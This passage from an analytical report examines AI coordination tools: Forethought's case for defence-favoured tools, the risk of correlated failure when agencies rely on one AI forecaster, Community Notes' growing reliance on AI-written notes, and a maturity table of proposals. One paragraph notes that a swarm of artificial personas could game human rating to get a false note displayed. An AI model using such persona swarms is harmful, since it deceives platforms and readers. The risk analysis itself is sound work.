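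Forethought replies that developers should choose "defence-favoured" tools, which are more likely to protect society than to help people attack it. It argues that better coordination could bring large benefits, such as helping the public organise against plotters. It also argues that someone will probably build these tools anyway, so careful developers should start early and influence their design. It considers some uses especially safe, such as open facilitation and widely available tools that find weaknesses in an organisation's rules.

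Large groups plausibly have more to gain from coordination tools, because small groups already find it easier to coordinate. If every pair of members needs an hour to reach an understanding, five plotters need 10 hours and 1,000 citizens need 499,500. A tool that cuts this time by 99 per cent reduces the plotters' total to six minutes and the citizens' to 4,995 hours. Real citizens would narrow this gap by electing representatives instead of talking in pairs, but a tool can still help the public more in total while letting a small group act faster.

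The claim that open facilitation is safe also depends on the facilitation staying open, and a cartel can privately run the same software that a company publishes for public meetings. Tools that find weaknesses in rules favour defenders only if defenders also have the tools and can fix the rules before someone exploits them. Forethought's case for starting early depends on later developers copying the safeguards along with the useful features. Forethought acknowledges that the balance of benefits and harms is still an open question.

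### A shared tool as a new point of failure

Relying on a good tool can also make a group's judgement worse. Suppose five agencies each have an analyst who is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 94 per cent of the time. If all five switch to the same AI forecaster, which is right 90 per cent of the time, each agency becomes more accurate, but the group is right only 90 per cent of the time. The chance that all five are wrong rises from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 10.

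Analysts read the same reports, so their errors are never fully independent, and a sufficiently accurate machine forecaster would beat their majority judgment. Agencies can keep some of the benefit of both the machine's forecasts and the analysts' separate judgments by having analysts write down their own estimates before they see the machine's.

Community Notes already shows signs of this dependence. Among posts with a displayed note in June 2026, 42 per cent had no note proposed by a human. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that contributors saw the AI note and were satisfied with it. But if the AI writers stopped working, similar posts would have no human note ready. Volunteers might write more again, unless they had lost interest or practice.

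The human raters are another weak point because the system depends on them being separate people. A swarm of artificial personas with long and varied rating histories might be able to get a false note displayed. X requires agreement across different viewpoints, which makes this harder than winning a simple majority but does not verify that each rater is a person.

### What is ready and what would work in a crisis

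| Proposal | Maturity | Main cost | Who must adopt it | Use during a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI-written Community Notes** | In daily use on X | About $0.01 to $0.10 per post by Forethought's estimate, plus raters' time | Platforms and volunteer raters | Helps, but often hours late |
| **Reliability tracking** | Early prototypes | Cents to hundreds of dollars per person assessed | Browsers, newsrooms or readers | Shows past reliability, but can't verify a new claim |
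| **On-demand forecasting** | Usable now | Computing and staff time for checking | Agencies that make joint decisions | Fast, but least reliable for unfamiliar events |
| **Scenario planning** | Basic versions feasible | Hundreds of simulations and expert review | Emergency planners | Most useful beforehand |
| **AI mediation** | Tested in experiments | Participants' time | Everyone in the group | Too slow if a decision is due within minutes |
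| **AI negotiation** | Low-stakes trials feasible | Strong security for serious uses | All parties | Unsuitable for high stakes so far |
| **Societal Capacity Assessment Framework** | One trial with public data | Data collection and drills | Governments | Finds gaps beforehand |

The number of people who must adopt a tool may be a bigger obstacle than its price. A government can start testing its agencies' response times by itself, but a negotiation system is useless until both sides trust it, and each side has little reason to prepare for one if it expects the other to refuse. Forethought expects businesses to adopt coordination tools sooner than governments and diplomats, although some of the greatest public benefits would come from diplomacy.

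The tools also need electricity, a network and a working AI supplier, any of which may fail in the emergency the tools are meant to help with. Two flood agencies could use AI forecasts and scenarios in the dry season to agree on the river level at which both will send out their crews. If they write that level on paper and practise the response, they can still act together when the network is down.
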